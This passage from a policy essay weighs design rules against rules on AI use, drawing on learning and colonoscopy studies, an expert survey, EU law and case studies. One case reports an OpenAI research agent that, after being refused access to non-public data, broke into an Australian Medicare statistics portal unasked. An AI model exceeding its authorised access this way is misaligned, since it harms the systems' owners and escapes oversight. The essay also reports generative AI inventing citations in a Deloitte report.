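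The participants had probably missed some practice or lost patience, since 15 minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. Their pay also did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately and do not know whether the effect would last an hour or build up over years. They want developers to build AI that protects people's long-term abilities, but they doubt that surface changes, such as a chatbot that asks questions before it answers, would be enough.

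### Students who learned more with AI

Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They allowed some students to use AI, mostly an ordinary version of ChatGPT. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, whose average was 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though a gap of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

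Part of the first gain may have come from cheating. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cut the estimated effect by almost half. No one broke the rules a week later. Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

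These students learned more from a product without special safeguards, which undermines the idea that ordinary chatbots generally make people worse at thinking and complicates the case for design as the remedy. In the conversation logs, 61% of those who used the AI worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. The students who had it do the work submitted better essays than the group without AI, but they had no advantage a week later, when everyone wrote without help. Students in both this study and the Turkish one could get complete answers from a chatbot, so how people use a product must account for some of the difference in results.

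The task probably mattered too. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same amount of time, and almost all the students used most of it, whereas students at home can let AI finish their homework and do something else. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, concluded that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. It was not an experiment, but it covered almost three years of ordinary study.

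Two smaller studies suggest that design helps less reliably than the Turkish result implies. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), access to an AI tutor improved homework in a course on mathematical proof but not exam results. In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students who used a chatbot in a guided way averaged 70 in the final exam, while those who used it freely and those who did not use it both averaged 56. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also grouped students by how they actually used the chatbot, so the guided group may simply have contained more conscientious students.

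### Doctors before and after AI

Reliance on AI may keep students from gaining a skill, and it can also make caseworkers and doctors lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence of such loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced the software and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a type of growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors apparently became worse at finding adenomas on their own, but the study was not randomised,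 and the patients might have differed between the two periods.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

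| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while they had AI. Six of the 13 doctors found growths less often after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary.

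The Norwegian study is also too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, which would matter to patients, though it would be a little smaller than the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which lasted long enough that their growing experience could have hidden some damage from AI.

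Neither study tested a different design. Better software would presumably help patients while it was running, but it would not maintain doctors' skills for when it failed. Hospitals could require doctors to do some examinations without it, although the Polish doctors were already doing so when their detection rate fell. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* notes that the US aviation regulator advised pilots to minimise their use of autopilot to maintain their flying skills. That advice addresses how pilots use autopilot without changing its design.

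### Attachment to a chatbot and dependence on a supplier

Emotional dependence is harder to study by experiment, because researchers can't easily assign people to confide in a chatbot for years. In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what kind of conversations they had, but participants chose how much to use it. Those who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and socialised less.

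Heavy use may have made participants lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. The trial doesn't show which, so it is weaker evidence of harm than the experiments on learning. Designers can affect how attached people become, for example by making a chatbot less flattering or having it suggest a break, but it is unclear whether this would give lonely people more company.

An organisation's dependence on its supplier is different from all of this because it can arise without anyone in the organisation losing any ability. The Norwegian clinics could switch off their software because they still had doctors who could work without it, whereas the imagined benefits office has no experienced investigators left. A supplier could make leaving easier by letting customers export their records in a standard format, which is partly a design choice. But it would have little commercial reason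 to do so, and the office would still have no experienced investigators.

### How a better system can let more errors through

In the earlier clinic example, doctors stopped checking the results of better software, which made each failure more harmful. Less checking can also increase the number of errors that get through. Suppose the benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year with software that gets 5% of them wrong. Caseworkers check 90% of the results and, for simplicity, catch every error in those. Of the 500 errors, 50 get through. The supplier then reduces the software's error rate to 2%.

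| Software | Errors made | Results checked | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (5% wrong) | 500 | 90% | 50 |
| New (2% wrong), same checking | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| New (2% wrong), less checking | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Newer still (0.5% wrong), no checking | 50 | 0% | 50 |

The calculation is:

errors that get through = number of claims × error rate × share of results nobody checks

If the caseworkers go from checking 90% of the results to checking 50%, twice as many errors get through, even though the software makes 60% fewer. The error rate has fallen to two-fifths of its old level, but the unchecked share has risen fivefold. To do no worse than before, the caseworkers would have to check at least 75% of the results.

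The danger is greatest where people used to check carefully. An office that had checked only half of the old software's results would have let 250 errors through, so the new software would be an improvement even if everyone stopped checking. A large enough gain in accuracy also solves the problem, as the last row shows. At an error rate below 0.5%, the office would do better with no checking than it did with the old software and careful staff, at least until the error rate rose without anyone noticing.

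People might check less as software improves because they find fewer errors. A caseworker who checks 20 results a day finds about one error a day with the old software, but only one every two and a half days with the new. An expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought that generative AI is "nearly accurate so the stakeholders lose their sense of suspicion". Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used detection software, which suggests that they searched less of the screen themselves.

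But none of the experiments described here varied an AI's accuracy to see how much people checked its answers, so the 50% is only an assumption. The Turkish students relied on a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, so a less accurate system does not necessarily make people more careful. The students may not have known enough maths to spot its mistakes.

Design could also help. Suppose the new software marked 20% of its results as doubtful, and those contained 80% of its errors. Caseworkers who checked only the marked results would miss 40 errors, fewer than with the old software, and do less than a quarter of the work. The office would still have to give them time for those 2,000 checks, and the AI Act sets no minimum amount of checking.

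### What 272 experts worry about

Experiments on fractions and colonoscopies can't show how serious dependence is compared with other dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous reasons, and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025.

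For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated how likely it was to cause harm at each of five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. All the experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24.

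Power centralisation, meaning that AI concentrates power and wealth in a few hands, ranked fourth by severity, with an average of 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks tied at 3.49. It ranked second among top concerns, chosen by 23.5%. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from it at 18% if nobody took new precautions, and at 11% if governments and companies took practical, affordable ones.

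This is a control concern. The study argues that safeguards built into models cannot resolve it, because it arises from market structure and from who receives the benefits. That argument supports premise 3 for control, but it is an interpretation of the experts' answers and of other research, and the study did not test any remedy.

Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among top concerns but only 20th by severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered, since only experts on a risk rated its severity, while everyone chose their top concerns. The severity scale probably explains more of the difference. It covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, damage to democracy and loss of privacy, but not loss of skill or judgement. If a generation of students never learned to construct an argument, an expert would have to express that as financial losses or damage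 to democracy for it to count. Five years is also a short time for such a harm to appear. The authors acknowledge that the scale may suit sudden harms better than gradual ones.

Americans ranked cognitive dependency second of 20 harms in Anthropic's poll, but comparing this with the experts' ranking doesn't show that the public exaggerates a danger experts consider minor. Americans could select every harm that concerned them personally, while the experts had to choose three. The Delphi study also splits what the public fears between two categories. Its "overreliance" includes emotional attachment and using AI in a medical emergency, while people "becoming cognitively enfeebled" falls under a separate risk, loss of human agency.

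The experts' own answers also differ in a way that resembles Slovic's findings on nuclear power, where laypeople called some hazards riskier than their own estimates of deaths implied. Some experts here may have given weight to something the severity scale left out. Specialists in the study don't expect overreliance to be among the most destructive risks by 2030, which is a reason for a regulator with little money to deal with other risks first. The study can't show that people are wrong to fear losing the ability to think for themselves, because it didn't measure whether that was happening. The experts may also be more worried about AI than others in their field, since many people who answer surveys about AI risk do so because it worries them.

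For most risks, the experts gave the main responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. One expert made an exception for overreliance, arguing that companies that buy AI "can and will ignore even effective mitigations" and should be held responsible for the results. For example, a school that bought the Turkish tutor could still leave the ordinary chatbot available on every laptop.

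## Cases from deployed systems: failures of design and failures of use

A school decides whether to leave an ordinary chatbot on every laptop, and no experiment on the software can predict that decision. Records of systems already in use show what organisations decided and what happened to the people affected. They also make it possible to test premise 3 directly by asking, for each case, whether a better model would have prevented the harm.

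### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance, which the Tax Administration pays in advance and checks later. From 2013 the Tax Administration used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk that they contained errors, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

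The model had a serious design fault. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the model used whether applicants had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. The authority later fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million, partly for this.

But most of the harm came from what officials did after a check. If a parent could not account for part of her childcare costs, officials could reclaim the whole year's allowance. A mother who had received €12,000 but couldn't prove she had paid the last €300 of her own share might have to repay all of it. Officials also refused payment plans to parents they accused of acting with intent or gross negligence. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, many of whom fell deep into debt.

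Many parents objected, but the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. In 2021 it reviewed its rulings and admitted that it had kept to this approach for too long. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the report of a parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials under oath, concluded that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021, and a broader parliamentary inquiry in 2024 again blamed all three branches.

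A model without the nationality indicator would have discriminated less and spared some families a check, but it would not have changed the repayment rule. Because the model was meant to find applications with errors, a more accurate version might have found more parents with a missing receipt and exposed them to ruinous repayment demands. Some victims were harmed for reasons other than a score. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that officials had stopped the allowance of more than 200 families because they suspected the childminding agency that the families used.

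This case strongly supports premise 3, although it is only partly about AI, since officials could have applied the same rule with paper files. It also complicates the argument for human review, a remedy many survey respondents would want. A person did review the high-scoring applications, but this gave parents little protection because the reviewer was given no reasons for the score and had a harsh rule to apply.

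### Facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, uses cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people it is looking for. The software immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't match. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the cameras led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the report's false alert rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces, or ten people.

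These are the force's own figures, and they leave out wanted people whom the cameras missed. Still, a system that produces one false alert for every 96 arrests is working largely as intended.

Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The force said that the sample was very small and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. Whether this imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about once in 18 times, and if a quarter were, about once in 2,400 times. A watchlist with many Black people on it could also produce the imbalance, because a face can only match someone on the list. In that case the police could reduce the imbalance by changing the list, without changing the software.

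In February 2024 the cameras near London Bridge mistakenly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court. *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court of Justice's summary of its judgment of 21 April, shows that little of the case concerned accuracy. The claimants argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the cameras, in breach of their rights to privacy, expression and assembly.

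The court disagreed. It found that the policy limits the cameras to three kinds of deployment, including those at crime hotspots and major events, sets clear rules on who can go on a watchlist, and requires senior approval for each use. The claimants had not argued that facial recognition is unlawful in principle or that the policy is disproportionate, so the court did not decide either point.

Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, regrets this narrowness because it leaves open whether the police need the technology at all. He also explains that the force identifies hotspots by dividing London into hexagons, scoring each on three years of crime data and picking those in the top quarter for their local command area. Because hexagons are ranked only against others in the same command area, even the safest part of London has hotspots. This method is a decision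 about how to use the technology, so better cameras would not change it.

A better model might have distinguished Thompson from his brother, and an officer could have ended the encounter sooner even after a wrong match. But a better model would not help Carlo, who stays away from protests where the police use the cameras. Big Brother Watch objects in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that the technology "treats millions of innocent people like suspects" and that Parliament has never passed a law to govern it. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, made a similar complaint about legal authority, and others about transparency and race, in the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (February 2026).

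Accuracy has helped the police expand their use of live facial recognition. When the Metropolitan Police won in court, its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the technology "highly accurate" in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The force had also tested cameras fixed to street furniture in Croydon, south London, for six months. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the cameras scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert.

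The judges had declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the question speculative. Two months later, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported plans for fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In November, Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised a trial in which 100 officers carry handheld devices that can scan people's faces without their consent.

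People who object to mass scanning may well be a minority, since nine in ten people in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey considered police use of facial recognition beneficial. But each improvement in the software gives the police another reason to do more of the scanning these people object to.

### An agent in an Australian health portal

Other cases support rules on design. On 19 June 2026 OpenAI was running an AI agent internally to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament. OpenAI said it found no evidence that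 the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

Nobody had asked the agent to break into anything. A model that reliably stopped when a website refused it access would have prevented the breach, and rules on misalignment and testing are meant to produce such models. The people whose government ran the portal had no chance to object, because they didn't know the agent existed.

Even here, the model was not the only cause. Someone at OpenAI decided to give internet access to an agent that lacked the usual safeguards, and the portal had a security flaw. Tighter limits on where the agent could go, or a better-protected portal, might have stopped the agent without any change to the model.

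Scimex's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself* collects experts' reactions to another breach, in which an agent reached the open web during a test and broke into a company.

The late disclosure was a separate, human failure. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of test and training runs. The company took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare uses for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

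The delay of about three months had three parts. OpenAI might have found the breach sooner if it had monitored its own agents better, which is partly a matter of design. But the company then knew about the breach for four weeks and chose not to tell the Australian government, and the government itself was responsible for the last nine days. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's anger at the delay, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he raised it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. With a safer model, OpenAI would have had nothing to disclose. Once a breach has happened, though, only a duty to report it by a deadline addresses the worry that a company can keep it secret. According to Information Age, the breach has given the Australian government more reason to introduce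 an AI safety law in 2027.

An Australian case also supports the argument for better design. The consultancy Deloitte charged the government A$439,000 for a report on how it enforces welfare rules. Academics found that the report cited works that do not exist and misstated a court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged some use of generative AI, corrected the report and refunded part of the fee, according to *Government of Australia*, a page in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. A model that never invented references would have prevented this, but a junior consultant could also have caught the false references by spending an afternoon looking them up.

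### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, were looser than those for ordinary customers but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

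In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that all his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that the department then ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

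Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority considered the company's conduct, not its motives. A supplier that is willing and able to enforce limits on its product could therefore be a risk even if it means no harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing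 that Congress had written the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

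Better design would settle part of the dispute. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons largely because Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. A reliable later model would remove most of that objection. One of the appeals judges, Gregory Katsas, also raised reliability at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes his concern that "the model is still unpredictable".

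The objection to surveillance is harder to answer this way. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a design concern. But it also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more capable model would make that problem worse.

Neither kind of improvement would determine who sets the limits. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of essential military AI should not keep control over lawful uses. This argument has some merit, since Americans elect their government but not Anthropic. But the people whom mass surveillance would cover had no part in the negotiations either. Anthropic's own poll found that Americans had little trust in both AI companies and the federal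 government, which suggests that few would be happy with either side making the final decision.

So far the documented harm is mainly commercial. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. The case therefore supports premise 3 more as evidence of a feared harm than of an actual one, but it is the clearest example of a concern about control that a safer model would not reduce.

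### Why nobody can yet count the causes

The AI Incident Database's main listings group incidents by the organisations and systems involved and count the reports about each incident, so they don't show how often failures of design and failures of use happen. The Medicare breach and Deloitte's invented references, for example, have five reports each.

Some researchers have classified the incidents by cause. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts the database's entries by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether anyone intended it and whether it happened before or after deployment. These categories don't quite match the distinction between design and use. For example, a police camera's wrong match happens after deployment, as does a correct match that a passer-by thinks the police should not have made. Another scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, records suspected technical failures, but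 it covers only some of the incidents and was not designed to record whether the use itself was the problem.

Coding the five cases by hand shows why a simple count would be difficult even with better categories.

| Case | Who chose the use | Who could object | Would a better model have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare allowance | Tax Administration | Parents, but the highest court upheld the repayment rule until 2019 | Partly: less discrimination, same repayment rule |
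| London facial recognition | Metropolitan Police | Passers-by, by avoiding the area or going to court | Partly: fewer wrong matches, as much scanning |
| Medicare breach | OpenAI | Nobody in Australia, until it was over | Yes for the breach, no for the month of silence |
| Deloitte report | Deloitte | The department that paid for it, after academics found the errors | Yes, and so would checking the references |
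| Pentagon and Anthropic | Department of War | Anthropic, through its contract and the courts | Mostly no |

Four of the five cases had at least one cause in the design and one in the use. A database that allows one cause per incident would have to drop one of them, and one that allows several would need a rule for deciding which mattered more. Counting incidents would also ignore their size. The Dutch scandal and Deloitte's report would each count as one entry, though the scandal ruined families and the report cost Deloitte part of its fee.

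The five cases can't show how common each kind of failure is, because they aren't a random sample. They were chosen to cover different kinds of concern, and each has court rulings, official documents or wide press coverage. A selection of chatbots that gave dangerous medical advice, for example, would have made design look much more important. The cases can show only that a better model would prevent some harms but not others.

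Even a complete database of reported incidents would have the same gap as the AI Act. Journalists write about wrongful arrests and hacked portals, which are easy to recognise as failures. If an accurate ranking tool keeps a capable woman from getting an interview, she probably won't know, and neither will anyone who compiles incidents.

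## Rules on use, liability and market power

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the supermarket whose software ranked the woman 140th will have to tell her that it uses such a tool and, if she asks, explain the tool's role. What she can do with that explanation depends mostly on other laws. Some of these regulate decisions or employers, some let people claim compensation, and others limit the power of a few large suppliers.

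### The right not to be judged by software alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These rights apply even when the software makes no mistake, so Article 22 directly addresses concerns about deployment and control.

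The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA gave OQ her score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied information.

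If the CJEU had accepted this argument, OQ would have had nobody to ask how the score was calculated. The lender generally doesn't know, and the agency would not have counted as making a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected.

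The supermarket's recruiter read 30 of the 200 CVs, so the ranking alone decided the outcome for the other 170 applicants. The GDPR gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. The woman therefore has a good argument that Article 22 covers her, although the ruling was about credit and a separate scoring company. An applicant ranked 12th, whose CV the recruiter read and rejected, would have a weaker argument.

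The supermarket could not convincingly argue that it needed the software to hire anyone, because a person could read 200 CVs in ten hours at three minutes each. But the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to relax the rule, in a data law package separate from the AI Act amendments. AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that the proposal moves away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, makes a similar criticism.

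A May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, still describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but adds that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. The ten hours would no longer count against the supermarket. The woman could still ask for a person to reconsider her application, but she would have to know about this right and use it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Talks can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the current rule still applies.

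Some evidence suggests that data protection rights work in practice. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how Uber drivers used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human staff had little more than a symbolic role when Uber dismissed several drivers for alleged fraud. But an organisation supported those drivers, and their success doesn't show how often rejected job applicants use these rights, or how often an employer then changes its decision.

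### Rules for people who work through apps

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than Article 22, but only for people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. It bars these companies from processing data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. Even if the algorithm assessed the worker correctly, a human must make any decision to suspend or close the account, and the worker can ask for written reasons and a review, which the company must answer within two weeks.

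Most of these workers can't rely on the directive yet. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026, and a directive generally binds private companies only through such laws. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by the day before the deadline. They say about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

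In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, adopted a convention on platform work, which will bind only the countries that ratify it. Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) calls the convention a major step forward but finds some of its language on automated decisions vague.

Neither agreement helps the woman, because the supermarket is an ordinary employer. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that no current EU law covers every tool that ordinary employers use to manage people, and that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. The Commission hoped to adopt a proposal for a Quality Jobs Act in early December 2026, with a chapter on such tools. Aloisi and De Stefano want it to guarantee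 independent human review and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. Parliament and the Council would still have to approve any such law.

### Who pays for the harm

Americans chose legal liability for AI companies more often than any other remedy in Anthropic's poll. The EU has just extended product liability to AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes clear that software is a product and that AI developers count as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

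Proving a defect in AI can be very hard for someone who can't see inside it, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. It must presume a defect, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise, if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question;
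- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by contract or by blaming a hacker who exploited a security flaw in the product.

But only certain kinds of damage count. The final text from the Council of the EU (2024) lists death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives the example of psychological harm that might follow if a chatbot led someone to harm himself. A man who became depressed after months of using a companion chatbot could perhaps claim, if he could show that the product was defective. He couldn't claim for losing touch with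 his friends or getting worse at making decisions.

The woman could not get compensation under this directive even if the tool ranked her low because of her sex, since discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability under it. She could still sue under equality law, or seek compensation under the GDPR if the supermarket had broken Article 22.

The directive therefore mostly strengthens rules on design. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a company that breaks a safety rule becomes easier to sue. A benefits office that used a well-made fraud score harshly would not be liable under the directive. The people who asked for liability in Anthropic's poll may have meant something broader.

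It is too early to know the directive's effect, because it applies only to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had written it into national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Five others, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress.

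The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have been more useful to the woman. The Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that a fault had caused the harm. The Commission's examples included a person who suffers discrimination when an employer uses AI to recruit.

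The proposal would have made such claims easier to prove, but it would not have helped someone whom an accurate tool had ranked fairly. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, and it formally did so in October. The US vice president, JD Vance, had criticised EU regulation shortly before the announcement, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

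### Public buyers and their suppliers

A public body can set conditions when it buys an AI system, before it becomes dependent on the supplier. In Global Government Forum's *Troubling or trusted* (2025), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute explains why the public might want such conditions. The Institute's research found that people worry more about uses such as welfare assessment when a private company makes the technology than when a government body, charity or university does. Parker connects this worry to the profits and motives of large technology companies, which better-designed software wouldn't change.

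She also warns that governments can become locked in to the few companies that control advanced models and the computers that run them. In July 2025 the UK government announced partnerships with OpenAI and with Google, which would provide free technology. Free technology can still be expensive to replace. Suppose changing supplier would cost the benefits office €2 million, mostly to move its records and train new investigators. Over the life of the contract, its current supplier could then charge almost €2 million more than an equally good rival before switching would save the office money. If the office had required its records in a standard format and kept some investigators, switching might cost €500,000, and the supplier could overcharge by much less.

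The EU's Data Act helps a little. Since September 2025 it has required cloud companies to let customers move to a competitor. But no law makes the office keep its investigators, and a small city may lack the expertise to negotiate good terms with a large company. Contracts can also remove protections, as the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Claude would have done. Procurement would help the woman only if she had applied to a public employer that required, for example, a person to read every CV.

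### One ranking tool or five

Competition law deals with the power of suppliers more generally. The EU lets a company become dominant by selling a better product, but forbids it to abuse that position, for example by shutting out rivals. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta had abused a dominant position by restricting other AI companies' access to WhatsApp. The Commission can also block mergers that would seriously reduce competition.

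This could matter to the woman even if it didn't make any ranking tool more accurate. Suppose her town has five large employers, and any ranking tool puts a capable applicant too low to get an interview 20% of the time. If all five use the same tool and it assesses her the same way each time, she has a one in five chance of losing every interview. If they use five different tools with the same error rate but independent mistakes, the chance falls to 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000.

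In practice the tools' mistakes would overlap, especially if several vendors built their products on the same general-purpose model, so the benefit would be smaller. Competition would not stop employers from leaving most of the CVs unread, and it might encourage vendors to sell their products before testing them properly.

### A say before the system arrives

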